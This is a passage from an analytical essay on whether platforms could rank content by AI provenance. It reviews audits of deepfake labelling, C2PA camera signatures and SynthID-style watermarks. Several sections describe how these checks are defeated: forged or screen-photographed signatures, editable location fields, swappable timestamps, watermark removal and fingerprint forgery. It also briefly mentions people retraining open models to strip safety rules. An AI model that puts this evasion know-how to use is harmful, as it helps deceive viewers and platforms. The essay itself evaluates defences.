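Files straight from a generator are an easy case, since nobody has edited, screenshotted or reposted them. To see what the platforms label in practice, Rijsbosch and colleagues used new accounts to search for 20 keywords at the end of August. Fifteen were on subjects where deception could harm the public, such as "war", "storm", "trump" and "migrants", and five were about AI, such as "deepfake" and "madewithai". They then randomly sampled 125 posts per platform from the results, 100 from the risk keywords and 25 from the AI keywords.

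Three of the researchers judged whether each post was generated or substantially manipulated, and then whether it was a deepfake under European Commission guidelines. They took a deepfake to be content that realistically shows something that exists or plausibly could, and that would seem authentic to an inexperienced viewer watching it once at normal speed. This includes an invented flood in an invented street, so the category is close to the realistic material that Meta wants labelled.

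They found 75 deepfakes, 43 of them among the 400 posts returned by searches for risk keywords. Only 14 of those 43, or 33%, carried a platform's AI label. With so few deepfakes, the true share labeled in such searches could plausibly be between about 20% and 48%.

The paper's abstract calls these labels "platform-applied", but its method also counts labels that creators added through the platform's tools. On X and YouTube, the researchers could not reliably tell who had applied a label. On Instagram and TikTok, creators had applied about 40% of the labels in the full collection. If the same share held for the 43 deepfakes, the platforms had recognised only about a fifth of them.

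It is also unclear why the other 29 had no label. Because platforms strip signals, an outsider can't tell whether a deepfake was uploaded with a C2PA record that the platform ignored or with no signal at all. Reading existing signals better would fix only the first problem.

The 59 deepfakes with available view counts, labelled and unlabelled, from both groups of keywords, had a median of 160,000 views and a mean of 8 million. The researchers collected what the platforms surfaced, which probably favours popular posts, so a typical deepfake may reach far fewer people. The figures do show that recommenders give some deepfakes very large audiences. The posts they collected included fabricated war footage and synthetic clips hidden inside longer compilations.

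The posts were hard to judge, and two annotators working independently agreed on 84% of the deepfake decisions. Their kappa was 0.68, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled their disagreements by discussion. They also required clear evidence before calling a post generated, so they probably missed the most skilful fakes. If the makers of those fakes also remove provenance signals, the true labelling rate is lower than 33%.

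Of the 500 posts, the annotators marked 323 as real or unclear, and five of those carried an AI label. The five may have been AI-generated posts that the annotators could not recognize, or human-made posts that a platform had wrongly labelled. If all five were human-made, the platforms wrongly labelled about 1.5% of the 323. This is the audit's only hint about false positives, because the upload test used no human-made files. A fuller test would also upload untouched photographs and ones with light AI retouching.

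### More labels from the platforms

Across all 10,722 posts, the share with an AI label rose steadily with upload date. The increase could come from more AI content, better detection or more disclosure, and the researchers could not separate these causes because they had not checked the full collection by hand. On YouTube, the share jumped for posts uploaded in the third quarter of 2026, soon after the company introduced its new detector in May.

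Among posts from risk keywords, Instagram had labelled 19%, TikTok 11%, YouTube 5% and X 1%. The differences partly reflect how much AI material each platform carries, but X is also the only one of the four that does not require creators to label anything.

The clearest change from 2025 is who applies the labels. In June 2025, the research group AI Forensics examined the top search results for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland. In *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) report that about half of the AI videos on TikTok had a label or a disclosure in the description, and that creators had applied all but one of the labels on TikTok. On Instagram, only 3 of 13 AI posts had a label.

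A second AI Forensics investigation that summer followed 354 TikTok accounts that posted almost nothing but AI videos. *Agentic AI Accounts* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) found that 55% of the posts had no disclosure of any kind and that TikTok itself had labelled only 1.38%. Just 10% of the accounts disclosed consistently, and about 30% never did. In 293 cases, a hidden field suggested that TikTok's software had checked the video and wrongly concluded that it was not AI-generated.

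A year later, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that TikTok and Instagram had each applied most of their labels themselves. The samples differ too much for an exact comparison, but sampling differences are unlikely to explain a rise from almost none to about 60%. This change makes provenance more usable in ranking because the platforms depend less on creators' honesty.

The 2025 investigation also found no link between labels and reach on TikTok. Views vary so much between videos that a loss as small as the one Carney and colleagues measured would be hard to see. Accounts devoted to AI may also attract viewers who don't mind AI content.

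### What a ranking rule would inherit

Suppose TikTok and X both decided to demote any realistic AI image they recognised. One creator posts an image made with CapCut on both platforms, and another posts one made with ChatGPT. Based on the September results, TikTok would demote the CapCut image and miss the ChatGPT one, while X would do the opposite. Each creator's reach would depend on which records each platform can read, though neither creator hid anything and both files carry a readable C2PA record.

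As with Deezer's detector, both rules would fall mostly on people who upload a tool's output unaltered.

How much this matters depends on the penalty. Under Meta's current rule, if Instagram recognises a beginner's Gemini video as AI-generated, the beginner can add a label and the video becomes eligible for recommendation again. Someone using Kling would have avoided this step, but the beginner loses little if Meta restores eligibility quickly. If Instagram instead permanently excluded every AI video it recognised, the choice of generator would decide whether the video could be recommended at all.

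Uneven recognition also weakens the incentive to disclose, which an average detection rate doesn't show. Instagram missed 18% of the test files. At that rate, if it permanently excluded the undisclosed AI posts it caught, disclosure would be the better choice in Wu and colleagues' model even for a creator whose post would lose three-quarters of its value if labelled.

But creators know which tool they used. Concealing a Gemini file gains them nothing if Instagram always detects such files, whereas concealing a Kling file is the better choice if Instagram never detects those and a label would do the creator any harm. Creators who compare results could move to the tools that a platform misses, and the detection rate would then fall even if the platform's software stayed the same. One test of two Kling files can't establish that Instagram always misses them, but a creator could find out with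 a few trial uploads.

Platforms could narrow the gap with existing methods. Rijsbosch and colleagues recommend that platforms read the standard signals consistently, keep them in the files after upload, and attach a signal whenever they apply a label. Each of these practices is already in place to some extent on at least one of the four platforms. YouTube also lets creators remove a label that its internal detector applied, but not one based on a more reliable signal. A ranking rule could likewise act automatically only on the more reliable signals.

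### Instagram's filings on synthetic media

EU law requires large platforms to file a statement of reasons, a short record of each moderation decision, in a public database. Platforms can tag the moderated content as "synthetic media". Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 9.31% of Instagram's statements from January 2025 to September 2026 had this tag, and that Instagram removed or demoted the content in 99.97% of those cases. X seems to use the tag too, but TikTok and YouTube do not.

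In *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, Sekwenz (2026) counted 153 million such statements from all platforms between September 2023 and April 2026. Facebook filed about 118 million of them and Instagram about 31 million. About 130 million recorded a removal, 19 million a demotion and only 1.4 million a label. Platforms acted on their own initiative in 98% of cases.

Sekwenz cautions that the tag describes the content and doesn't establish why the platform restricted it, so the figures don't show that Meta was already ranking by provenance on a huge scale. An AI-generated advertisement for a fake investment scheme could carry the tag even if the platform demoted it for fraud. The figures also count statements, not separate items.

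Platforms evidently record few of their ordinary AI labels in the database, so the filings do not show that labelling is rare. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that users saw AI labels on more than 330 million pieces of Instagram content in 29 days of October 2024. That is over 200 times the number of labelling decisions that all platforms together had tagged as synthetic media in two and a half years.

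The filings would be more useful if platforms recorded when they restricted a post because it lacked a disclosure. Researchers could then count how many posts Meta's December 2026 rule excludes. If Meta also reported how many of those creators added a label and how many won a review, researchers could see how often the rule corrects an omission and how often it penalises a human-made post.

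## Signed photographs and the case for raising them

Most of the AI-generated files in that audit carried a C2PA record identifying them as AI-made. Cameras can use the same standard to attach records to real photographs. A platform could rank these photographs higher in its feed, even if it couldn't recognise the fakes.

### From the camera to the feed

A Content Credential starts with assertions, which are statements about the file, such as the camera model, the time of capture or an edit. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* gives "Digital capture sampled from real life" and "Edited using Generative AI" as examples. One assertion ties the record to that one picture by including a hash of the image data, a short string that software computes from a file. Changing a single pixel produces a different string.

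The camera then gathers the assertions into a claim, which contains a hash of each one, and signs the claim with a private key stored in the device. If someone alters the picture, its hash no longer matches the one recorded in the assertion. If they change the assertion to match, it no longer matches its own hash in the claim, and changing the claim invalidates the signature.

Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which travels with the file in a certificate. A certificate authority issues the certificate to confirm who owns the key, since otherwise a forger could make a key and call it Sony's. The programs that check credentials, called validators, keep a trust list of the authorities they accept. A validator can reach three levels of approval:

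| Result | What the validator has confirmed | A file that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Well formed | The record follows the standard's format | Part of the record is damaged |
| Valid | The hashes match and the signature is correct | Someone brightened the picture in software that did not update the record |
| Trusted | The certificate comes from an authority on the trust list | A hobbyist signed the picture with a home-made key |

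A press photographer in a flooded town takes a picture of a submerged bridge, and her camera signs it. She then crops the picture and brightens the sky in an editing program. These edits change the pixels, so the camera's hash no longer matches the exported file. The program therefore writes a second record with a new hash and assertions listing both edits. It keeps the camera's record inside the new one as history and signs the result with its own certificate. Her newspaper may add a third record with its name.

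A validator can confirm that the latest signature matches the pixels in the file and that the camera signed something earlier. It can't compare the two pictures, because the file no longer contains the original, so it relies on the editing program to have listed every change. If the program leaves one out, the camera's signature won't reveal it.

When the newspaper posts the picture, the platform has to read the record before compressing the file, since compression also changes the data. It could then store a few facts with the post for its ranking software, for instance that a camera captured the picture and that the editor listed only a crop and a change of brightness. If the platform strips the record, as the audit found platforms usually do, the next site to receive a copy can't read it.

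### Who signs and who reads

Leica sold the first camera with built-in credentials in 2023, and other makers followed. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* signs still photographs at capture but, as of December 2026, not video. Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that individual photographers can now use the service if they have a paid licence and a compatible Alpha or Cinema Line camera.

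Phones matter more because most people take their pictures with one. Google's Pixel 10 Pro signs photographs under the C2PA standard. Apple chose its own design for the iPhone 18 Pro, which it announced in September 2026. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) explains that in one camera mode the phone signs the pixel data at the sensor, and Apple's servers then develop the picture and sign it. A platform that reads only C2PA records would not recognize these pictures as signed.

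AI generators and Adobe's editing programs sign files under the same standard, so a platform can't simply raise every item with a valid signature. It has to look for a trusted record that a camera took the picture, and decide which later edits are acceptable.

No reliable figure seems to exist for the share of genuine photographs that have a provenance record. Fstoppers' *Instagram's Optional AI Labels Are Worse Than No Labels at All* notes that most images have none, and the share is probably very small given the equipment required.

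C2PA opened a conformance programme in June 2025 to certify products and the authorities behind them. Golaszewski and colleagues object that certification relies largely on companies' reports about themselves, and that no one examines the product's functions or source code. The programme also sets no security requirements for validators, so a platform can't assume a certified validator's answer is correct.

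YouTube can show "Captured with a camera" in a video's expanded description if the creator used equipment that attaches secure metadata and nobody altered the sound or picture. Instagram has a similar label for photographs. Neither company has promised labeled items more reach, and no large platform appears to have announced a ranking boost for signed media. Some might apply one privately, but there is no public evidence that any does.

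### The argument for marking what is real

Mosseri argued for marking real media in a post on 1 January 2026. *Instagram chief Adam Mosseri says “polished” AI content is “dead”* (2026) reports that he also expected creators to turn to less flattering pictures because they feel more real. But generators can also imitate bad lighting, so a rough style will soon stop being a reliable sign of a real photograph. A signature added by the camera when the photo is taken would be much harder to imitate.

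People also have more reason to keep a mark on real media than on synthetic media. A press photographer gains by keeping a mark that shows her picture came from a camera, but someone who wants to deceive viewers will remove a mark that identifies an image as synthetic. Unlike a detector, a signature check needs no retraining as fakes improve.

The idea of authenticating footage when it is captured is older than generative AI. In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) recalls that he and his colleagues at the human rights group WITNESS began building trustworthy capture tools about fifteen years ago, partly because people were dismissing real footage from Syria as fake. They later argued that every camera should have a mode for proving what was real. Kodera (2026), writing for the Japanese outlet ITmedia, says people have come to see C2PA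 as a way of proving that real footage is real, rather than a way of exposing fakes. His example is Ukraine's public broadcaster, which faces wartime disinformation.

The main practical objection is that so many cameras would need to change. A handful of companies make the most popular AI generators, but billions of people own phones. Even if every phone sold from today signed its photographs and people replaced their phones every four years, only about half of phones would sign after two years. Mosseri's proposal also shifts much of the work from platforms and AI companies to camera makers and photographers, who didn't create the problem.

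It is also hard to define a real photograph. Phones already combine several exposures, sharpen faces and remove noise before the owner sees a picture. Apple avoids some of this problem by signing the sensor data itself, and advertises the result as showing "exactly what the camera sensor saw". A platform would still have to decide whether to give the same boost in ranking to an ordinary phone picture that shows a real event but is heavily processed.

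### What a missing signature tells a ranker

Suppose 10% of the images on a platform are fake, and none of the fakes has a camera signature. If 2% of genuine images are signed, out of 1,000 images there are 100 fakes, 18 signed genuine images and 882 unsigned genuine ones. The probability that an unsigned image is fake is 100 out of 982, or 10.2%, so the platform learns almost nothing from a missing signature.

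If 80% of genuine images are signed, only 180 genuine images are unsigned, and the probability that an unsigned image is fake rises to 100 out of 280, or 35.7%. In general, this probability is *φ* / (*φ* + (1 − *φ*)(1 − *a*)), where *φ* is the share of images that are fake and *a* is the share of genuine images that are signed. With 10% fakes, an unsigned image is more likely fake than genuine only when *a* exceeds about 89%.

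Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) make a similar argument in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*. Anyone can remove signed metadata before posting a file. To deter removal, a platform would have to treat missing metadata as suspicious, which makes sense only if nearly all content, synthetic or not, has signed metadata.

Boosting signed images avoids much of this difficulty while signatures are rare. The table is based on a hypothetical feed of images only, in which a signed image gets 20% more reach than an otherwise identical unsigned one and total reach stays the same.

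| Genuine images signed | Chance that an unsigned image is fake | Unsigned genuine images for each fake | Reach gained by a signed image | Reach lost by an unsigned image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10.2% | 8.8 | 19.6% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 12.2% | 7.2 | 15.8% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 18.2% | 4.5 | 10.1% | 8.3% |
| 80% | 35.7% | 1.8 | 4.9% | 12.6% |

When 2% of photographs are signed, photographers who sign gain a good deal from a ranking boost and everyone else loses almost nothing, because the loss is spread over nearly a thousand images. This gives photographers and camera makers a reason to adopt signing early. When 80% are signed, the same boost mostly penalizes people who can't sign.

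In this feed, raising the scores of signed images by 20% ranks the images in the same order as cutting the scores of unsigned images by a sixth. The two rules give different results once images compete with videos and text posts. If images made up a tenth of the feed and 2% of genuine ones were signed, the cut would reduce a genuine unsigned photograph's reach by about 15%, nearly all of it lost to videos and text. Raising signed images instead would reduce it by less than 0.1%. A rule that made unsigned images ineligible would remove 882 genuine images along with 100 fakes.

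The evidence supports only a modest uplift at first. If the platform values a genuine image at 1 and a fake at 0, and 2% of genuine images are signed, then a signed image is worth 1 and an unsigned one is worth 0.898 on average, which justifies an uplift of about 11%. The uplift would be higher if the platform counted fakes as harmful rather than worthless, as it might for pictures of a disaster or an election. It would be close to zero for cartoons and illustrations, which nobody expects to come from a camera.

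These figures hold only if forgers can't get a camera signature. If a million images include 100,000 fakes, and 2% of the genuine ones are signed, 18,000 genuine images are signed. Forgers would need to sign only 2,000 fakes to make 10% of the signed images fake, the same share as on the whole platform, and the uplift would then raise fakes as readily as real photographs. If 80% of genuine images were signed, the same 2,000 forgeries would make up about 0.3% of the signed ones. An uplift therefore does the least harm to unsigned photographers when few images are signed, which is also when forgers can most easily spoil it.

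### Forged, revoked and expired records

In 2025, Adam Horshack used a Nikon Z6 III to produce the signed AI image mentioned in the first section. Nikon revoked the certificate that November, but one certified tool could still accept the image because, as Golaszewski and colleagues explain, the C2PA specifications make checking for revocation optional. Another tool rejected the image but did not report the revocation.

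C2PA left checking for revoked certificates optional to protect privacy, because the only method it permits is to ask an online service about a particular certificate, which can reveal what someone is inspecting. Golaszewski and colleagues would prefer validators to download complete lists of revoked certificates, which the specifications forbid. A large platform could check certificates centrally for every upload, so it has less reason than an individual viewer to skip the check.

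Revocation also hurts honest owners of the same camera. A platform with an uplift would have to either keep raising possible forgeries or withdraw the uplift from every photograph that depends on the certificate. Knowing which pictures were signed before the flaw became known would help, but Golaszewski and colleagues found that an attacker can replace the trusted timestamp in a credential without detection, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. A forger can't change the date the platform received the upload, so the platform could keep the uplift for pictures posted before Horshack's demonstration and withdraw it from later ones.

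Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, showed that forgeries can carry a valid credential even from the phone camera app with C2PA's highest security rating. The paper also showed that a video no camera had captured could get YouTube's "captured with a camera" notice.

A signature doesn't always cover the whole file. The specifications let a signer exclude data, such as a photograph's location, so that people can delete it later. The Pixel 10 Pro leaves its location data unprotected in this way. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in one picture, and a certified validator displayed the false one without any warning. If a platform gave extra weight to signed photographs taken near a flood, someone could change the location of an unrelated signed picture to the flooded town and have it ranked higher. A ranking rule should ignore any field that the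 signature doesn't cover.

Credentials can also expire. A picture in a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. This is a serious problem for an election archive. It matters less for a feed if the platform checks the credential on upload and keeps the result, because a photograph gets most of its audience soon after posting.

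Validators that give conflicting results are hard for photographers to work around. If two platforms use different certified tools, one may raise a photograph that the other treats as unsigned, and the photographer has no obvious way to find out why.

Version 2.3 of the C2PA specifications, published in January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro both incorporated suggestions from Golaszewski and colleagues, though they write that version 2.4, published that April, addresses none of their concerns. They call C2PA a promising idea that people should not yet rely on for high-stakes uses such as journalism or legal evidence. A small uplift requires less reliability than legal evidence does, because a successful forger gains some extra reach but not an official finding that the picture is real. The risk of an uplift grows with its size, and presenting the uplift to viewers as proof of authenticity would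 invite the overconfidence that worries these researchers.

### Staged scenes and photographs of screens

A valid record of capture shows that a device with a certain key recorded the image data, and a careful validator can also confirm that the data has not changed since. The staged picture of soldiers handing out bread, from the first section, would still pass every check and receive the ranking boost.

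A forger can display an AI-generated image of a flood on a good monitor and photograph it with a signing camera. The camera has recorded real light, so the assertion "Digital capture sampled from real life" is accurate in a narrow sense, but the flood never happened. According to InfoQ, developers raised this objection to Apple's Reference Image as soon as the company published the design.

Sony's cameras can record information that lets the company verify that the subject was three-dimensional. This would stop someone from passing off a photograph of a fake image on a screen, but not from staging a scene with actors or a physical model. An honest photograph of a poster, a painting or a leaked document would presumably fail the same test, so a platform can't treat failure as proof of cheating.

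Signatures still help against mass-produced fakes. Someone can generate thousands of fake disaster pictures in a day by typing prompts. Photographing 10,000 of them from a screen to get them signed, at a minute each, would take about 167 hours. A determined forger could automate this, but it would still take more work than uploading the pictures directly, and staging real scenes would take far more effort. Ranking signed photographs higher therefore hinders floods of fakes more than it hinders a single well-prepared one, which can do great damage if it shows an important event.

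Old footage with a new caption is another common deception. A reliable capture date could help a platform detect that a picture described as yesterday's flood is three years old. First, C2PA would have to fix the weakness in its timestamps, or platforms would have to rely only on dates inside the signed assertions, and even then a camera's clock can be wrong.

### Older devices and smaller tools

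At present, the people best able to sign photographs own recent, expensive equipment. Someone who films a landslide on a five-year-old phone may be the only witness, but cannot get the uplift that a tourist with an iPhone 18 Pro could get for a picture taken an hour later. In the table, the loss to the person with the older phone is less than 1% while signatures are rare, but reaches 12.6% by the time 80% of genuine photographs are signed. The photographers still without signatures at that point would probably be poorer than average.

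WITNESS and its partners at the Guardian Project developed ProofMode, software that lets people record evidence about a picture without buying a new phone. But a signing key is easier to steal from an app on an old phone than from a protected chip, so a platform that accepts more devices also accepts more forgeries. Requiring the strongest hardware would help keep forgers from getting the ranking boost, but it would also exclude most people in the world.

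A platform could also treat pictures taken with the camera inside its own app as signed, since it can observe them being taken. This would cost users nothing, but it would favour people who use that camera over those who use another and upload the file later, much as Snapchat's exception favours its own AI tools.

### Anonymous witnesses

Signing can also expose people. Masnick (2026) retells a scenario from a WITNESS report on C2PA and privacy. A documentary filmmaker uses editing software that supports C2PA because her distributors require it, and gives her name, email address and country when she installs it. She later films corporate wrongdoing and wants to send the footage to investigative reporters anonymously. The software could attach details that identify her, although she has never used AI. WITNESS generally supports AI transparency rules, so it isn't objecting to provenance as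 such.

C2PA's supporters reply that nobody has to sign, that the core standard describes a file's history without requiring a person's name, and that creators can remove sensitive assertions. The World Privacy Forum confirms that the specifications provide for redaction and call for people to opt in. But it says some kinds of assertion can't be redacted and companies building C2PA products may not follow the privacy guidance. C2PA acknowledges in its study of possible harms that removed information may sometimes remain accessible and that state actors could abuse the system.

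Device makers can make it harder to identify anonymous photographers from signed pictures. If a camera signed every picture with the same certificate, an investigator could link an anonymous photograph to others the photographer had posted under her own name. Google designed the Pixel camera to use a new certificate for each image, which prevents this. Apple also promises anonymity, but developers quoted by InfoQ note that the guarantee depends on Apple's cloud service.

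Like a boost for verified accounts, an uplift for signed photographs pressures people to give up their anonymity. At 2% adoption, a witness who removes the provenance record for safety loses a possible gain of nearly 20% for a picture she may urgently want people to see. A platform could help by checking the credential privately at upload, storing only the fact that a trusted camera captured the picture, and deleting the identifying details from the public file and its own records. The witness would still have to trust the platform with those details during the check.

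### The trust list and small software makers

A photographer who edits a signed picture in a program without C2PA support loses its valid provenance record, even if the edit is slight. She can keep the record by switching to an editor that signs. If signed photographs got more reach, this need to switch would give a commercial advantage to large software companies such as Adobe, which helped found C2PA.

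C2PA is an open standard, so any developer may implement it without a licence from Adobe, and free software libraries make it fairly easy to write a correct record. But a small developer needs a certificate from an authority on the trust list before validators will report its records as trusted. The private key is also a problem for open-source programs. If the key is in the code or the installed program, anyone can copy it and sign a forgery in the program's name. If it is on a server, someone has to pay for the server and decide who may use it.

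A platform could limit this effect by accepting other evidence, such as the signed original, which a photographer could upload privately alongside the edited version. The platform could compare the two to check that the edit was only a crop or a change of brightness, whatever program made it. This is stronger evidence than an editing program's signed list of changes, but it needs more storage and computing, and the photographer has to entrust the platform with her original, including anything she cropped out.

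## Watermarks as a ranking signal

Signed records disappear when a platform strips a file's metadata, but a watermark is part of the picture itself. SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, was among the few signals to survive uploading in the audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues. Google announced SynthID for images in August 2023. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the Google DeepMind team behind the watermark, reports that SynthID has since marked more than ten billion images and video frames.

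### How a picture carries the mark

SynthID uses two neural networks. The encoder adds a mark to a finished image by slightly changing its pixels, and the decoder scores how likely any image is to contain the mark. Google trains them together so that the decoder can tell marked images from unmarked ones after random edits, while limiting how visibly the encoder changes the picture. These goals conflict because a stronger pattern survives more editing and can hold more information but is easier to see.

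The pattern can also hold a short hidden message, called a payload. The version of SynthID that Google offers to partners fits 136 bits into an image of 512 by 512 pixels, which is more than enough to identify the generator. A payload could also record whether a model generated a whole scene or only retouched a photograph. Without that information, a platform that demoted every marked image could repeat Instagram's 2024 mistake of labeling lightly edited photographs "Made with AI", since the encoder can mark any finished image however little of it came from AI. But Susser and colleagues note that a company could also use payloads to identify the account that made an item, which would turn the mark into a surveillance tool.

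The pattern is easiest to see in flat logos and nearly uniform images, so the team suggests leaving some of them unmarked. A platform can therefore infer even less from a missing mark when the image is a logo than when it is a landscape.

### Choosing the threshold

The platform has to decide how high a score counts as a detection. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) calculates such thresholds for openly available watermarks. One of these watermarks, PixelSeal, hides 256 bits. If a picture has no watermark, the decoder's output is like 256 coin flips and matches any given message in about 128 places. Requiring at least 167 matching bits keeps the chance of a false detection below one in a million.

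Suppose damage to a watermarked picture leaves only 160 of its watermark bits correct. A platform with a threshold of 167 correct bits would miss the watermark. Lowering the threshold to 150 would catch it, but about 0.36% of unwatermarked pictures would also pass by chance.

A platform that checks a billion clean uploads would flag about 1,000 of them at a false positive rate of one in a million, and a million at 0.1%, the rate that Gowal and colleagues used in their published tests. If 50 million of a billion uploads carried the mark, precision would be above 99.99% at the stricter rate and about 98% at the looser one. At the looser rate, 950,000 uploads without the mark would mistakenly lose reach.

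SynthID's designers prefer to compare an image's score with the scores of a set of images they know to be unmarked, rather than assume that unmarked images behave like coin flips. With *n* images in the set, the smallest false positive rate this method can guarantee is 1/(*n* + 1), so guaranteeing a rate of one in a million takes at least 999,999 images. The set also has to resemble the images people upload.

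Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* that this second condition is easy to break. They calibrated SynthID's text detector on general web text, aiming for a false positive rate of 1%. It worked well on more text from the same collection, but on Python code it wrongly flagged over a third of unmarked passages on average. They did not test SynthID on images, but three open image watermarks showed a milder form of the problem. After calibration on everyday photographs, between 12% and 40% of the secret keys they tried exceeded a 1.5% false positive rate on the least favourable type of image (the types tested included chest X-rays and screenshots of web pages).

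A key is the secret value that determines a watermark's pattern. If 90% of keys never flag human work and the other 10% flag a tenth of it, the average false positive rate is 1%, but a company that picked one of the bad keys would have a rate of 10%. Dao and colleagues explain that a fixed key reacts to features that many items share, so its errors recur on the same kinds of material. If a feed had 1,000 false flags among a billion uploads, they could fall repeatedly on a few people who post pixel art instead of being spread evenly.

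Dao and colleagues propose that a platform wanting an overall false positive rate of *α* test at a stricter threshold of *α*²/4, which is 0.0025% for a 1% target. Nearly all keys then stay within the target, and detectors for the three image watermarks still caught at least 99.9% of marked images. For a target of one in a million, PixelSeal would need about 186 matching bits instead of 167. The stricter threshold works only where theory gives the false positive rate, so it doesn't help detectors that rely on held-out examples, such as the SynthID text detector they tested.

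Google's method can also abstain when a score doesn't clearly show whether the content is watermarked. A ranker should treat an abstention as no signal, since a creator can't see it or contest it.

### Who marks and who can check

Other companies now use Google's SynthID too. In the audit, images from OpenAI and Runway carried it. Dao and colleagues report that Google uses SynthID for text in Gemini and that Anthropic has adapted it for Claude. OpenAI has its own text watermark, textGrain, which is optional for developers who use its models. It is also adding textGrain to its coding tool Codex in the EU. Meta and TikTok add their own marks to output from their AI tools.

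Google at first let only trusted testers check for SynthID, but according to Susser and colleagues, anyone can now use its detector, and OpenAI has opened a public checker that looks for SynthID among other signals. Meta uses its own and other companies' signals to label content but offers no public checker.

A public checker is of little use to a feed, which has to test every upload. Other platforms would need bulk access from Google, which would give Google some influence over what its rivals recommend. The audit doesn't show whether any of them already has this access. Instagram and X labelled the images from Gemini, OpenAI and Runway, but those files also carried signed C2PA records, so the platforms may have read those instead of the watermarks.

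Sharing the decoder itself would be a security risk. Susser and colleagues explain that most AI watermarks use the same key to add the mark and to read it, so anyone with the decoder could also put the mark on other people's work. Separate keys would solve this, but Susser and colleagues doubt that such marks will be very robust.

The largest gap in watermarking is in models that anyone can download. SynthID's encoder runs after the generator has finished, so someone who runs a generator on their own computer can skip it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), describes how people can run and alter such models without an account or a log of their activity. Meta's Llama language models alone had passed a billion downloads by March 2025. Some researchers have built marks into a model's weights, so that everything it makes carries them. These marks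 are harder to switch off, but developers have to choose to include them, and people who already retrain downloaded models to remove safety rules might try to remove the marks too.

Commercial developers also have mixed motives for watermarking. Fábrega and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI held back a watermark for ChatGPT in 2024, partly because it might reduce usage. A ranking penalty on watermarked content would strengthen the motive to withhold watermarks, because a generator whose output reaches fewer people on Instagram is less useful to anyone who wants an audience there.

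### Compression, cropping and re-recording

Gowal and colleagues tested the partner version of SynthID on 10,000 photographs and 30 common edits, including compression, rotation, filters and text overlays. At a 0.1% false positive rate, the decoder detected the watermark in 99.98% of edited images. It detected 99.72% when each edit was at its harshest setting and 98.06% when harsh edits were combined. The best open alternative detected 90.6% with edits at ordinary strength and 83.4% at the harshest. The developers ran these tests themselves and trained the system on a wide range of such edits, so an outside test might find lower detection rates.

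Kazempourradi and colleagues tested only openly available methods, which excluded SynthID. Their employer makes provenance software but developed none of the watermarks they compared. In their benchmark, PixelSeal kept 98.8% of its bits after ordinary JPEG compression, and all 85 test images still passed the 167-bit threshold. Cropping to the central quarter of each image left PixelSeal with about 83% of its bits (211 of 256) and Video Seal with 50%, which is chance.

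Some audio watermarks also survived compression. One version of the audio system AudioSeal kept 99.9% of its watermark bits after conversion to telephone quality and back, but another version lost its watermark completely.

The researchers then applied a tougher set of 79 edits to marked images, songs and video clips. They compared the watermark with a fingerprint, a short code that software computes from an item and looks up in a database of known items. The table shows how often each recognised the edited copies.

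| Medium | Watermark | Fingerprint | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images (TrustMark, DINOv2) | 62% | 61% | 69% |
| Audio (AudioSeal, Chromaprint) | 24% | 67% | 71% |
| Video (Video Seal, ISCC Video-Code) | 92% | 62% | 92% |

People make some of these edits every day. Neither the image watermark nor the fingerprint survived screenshots, and neither audio method survived changes in pitch or speed, which are common in short videos that use sped-up songs. The image watermark did better in a simulation of someone re-photographing a picture. Because screenshots remove the watermark, ranking on it could favour people who copy an image over the person who made it, as ranking on signed records can.

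The benchmark also shows that the false positive rate depends on which check the platform runs. TrustMark has a built-in check for whether an image contains any valid message, and its four versions wrongly flagged between 6% and 15% of unmarked images. When the researchers instead checked whether the decoded bits matched one expected message, none of the 85 unmarked images passed. A feed should therefore act on a watermark only if its payload names a known generator.

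### Removal and forgery

A watermark that survives a screenshot may not survive a deliberate attempt to remove it. Gowal and colleagues' main results cover ordinary edits. They write that perfect security against deliberate attacks is impossible, and that they aim to make attacks too expensive to carry out at scale for people without access to the system's internals. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite earlier research proving that one class of attack removes invisible watermarks from images.

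The study's own tests of deliberate attacks covered only fingerprints. An attacker who knew how the system worked could make an image unrecognisable to every learned fingerprint 100% of the time, with changes too small to see. Older, simpler fingerprints were more resistant, but the attack still defeated one of them, PDQ, for 22% of images at the same strength and 97% at four times that strength. These figures probably overstate the danger to a private system like SynthID, because attackers don't know its details.

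A weakness in a watermark is also slow to fix. Google can update the decoder at any time, but it can't recall images already in circulation, so it has to keep recognising marks from older encoders despite their faults.

Forgery makes a genuine item look AI-made. In the fingerprint tests, attackers tried to make an unrelated image match a registered one. Slight changes worked for 87% of images against one copy detector and 60% against another, but even much larger changes worked only 6% of the time against PDQ. Kazempourradi and colleagues conclude that a platform should treat a match as pointing to a possible record, which it still has to confirm.

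Gowal and colleagues suggest that Google store a fingerprint of everything its generators make, and accept an image as its own only if the watermark has the right payload and the image matches a stored fingerprint. A real photograph with a forged watermark would fail this check because Google never generated it.

Fingerprint matching becomes unreliable at scale. If any two unrelated images have a one in ten million chance of matching, a database of ten billion fingerprints would produce about 1,000 false matches for every photograph, and nearly every forgery would pass. The 136-bit payload could solve this because it has room for a separate serial number for each image, so the company would only need to compare the upload with the one fingerprint filed under that number. A forger would have to copy a real serial number and make the photograph resemble the image filed under it.

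### What a loss of reach adds

An AI label reduces a video's engagement slightly, by about 7% on TikTok according to Carney and colleagues, while exclusion from recommendations can eliminate nearly all of it. Suppose a video would earn $20 without a mark, a service charges $2 to remove marks and succeeds 80% of the time, and a failed attempt carries no extra penalty.

| What the platform does with a marked video | Loss to the creator | Expected gain from removal, before the $2 fee | Removal pays if the video is worth more than |
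|---|---|---|---|
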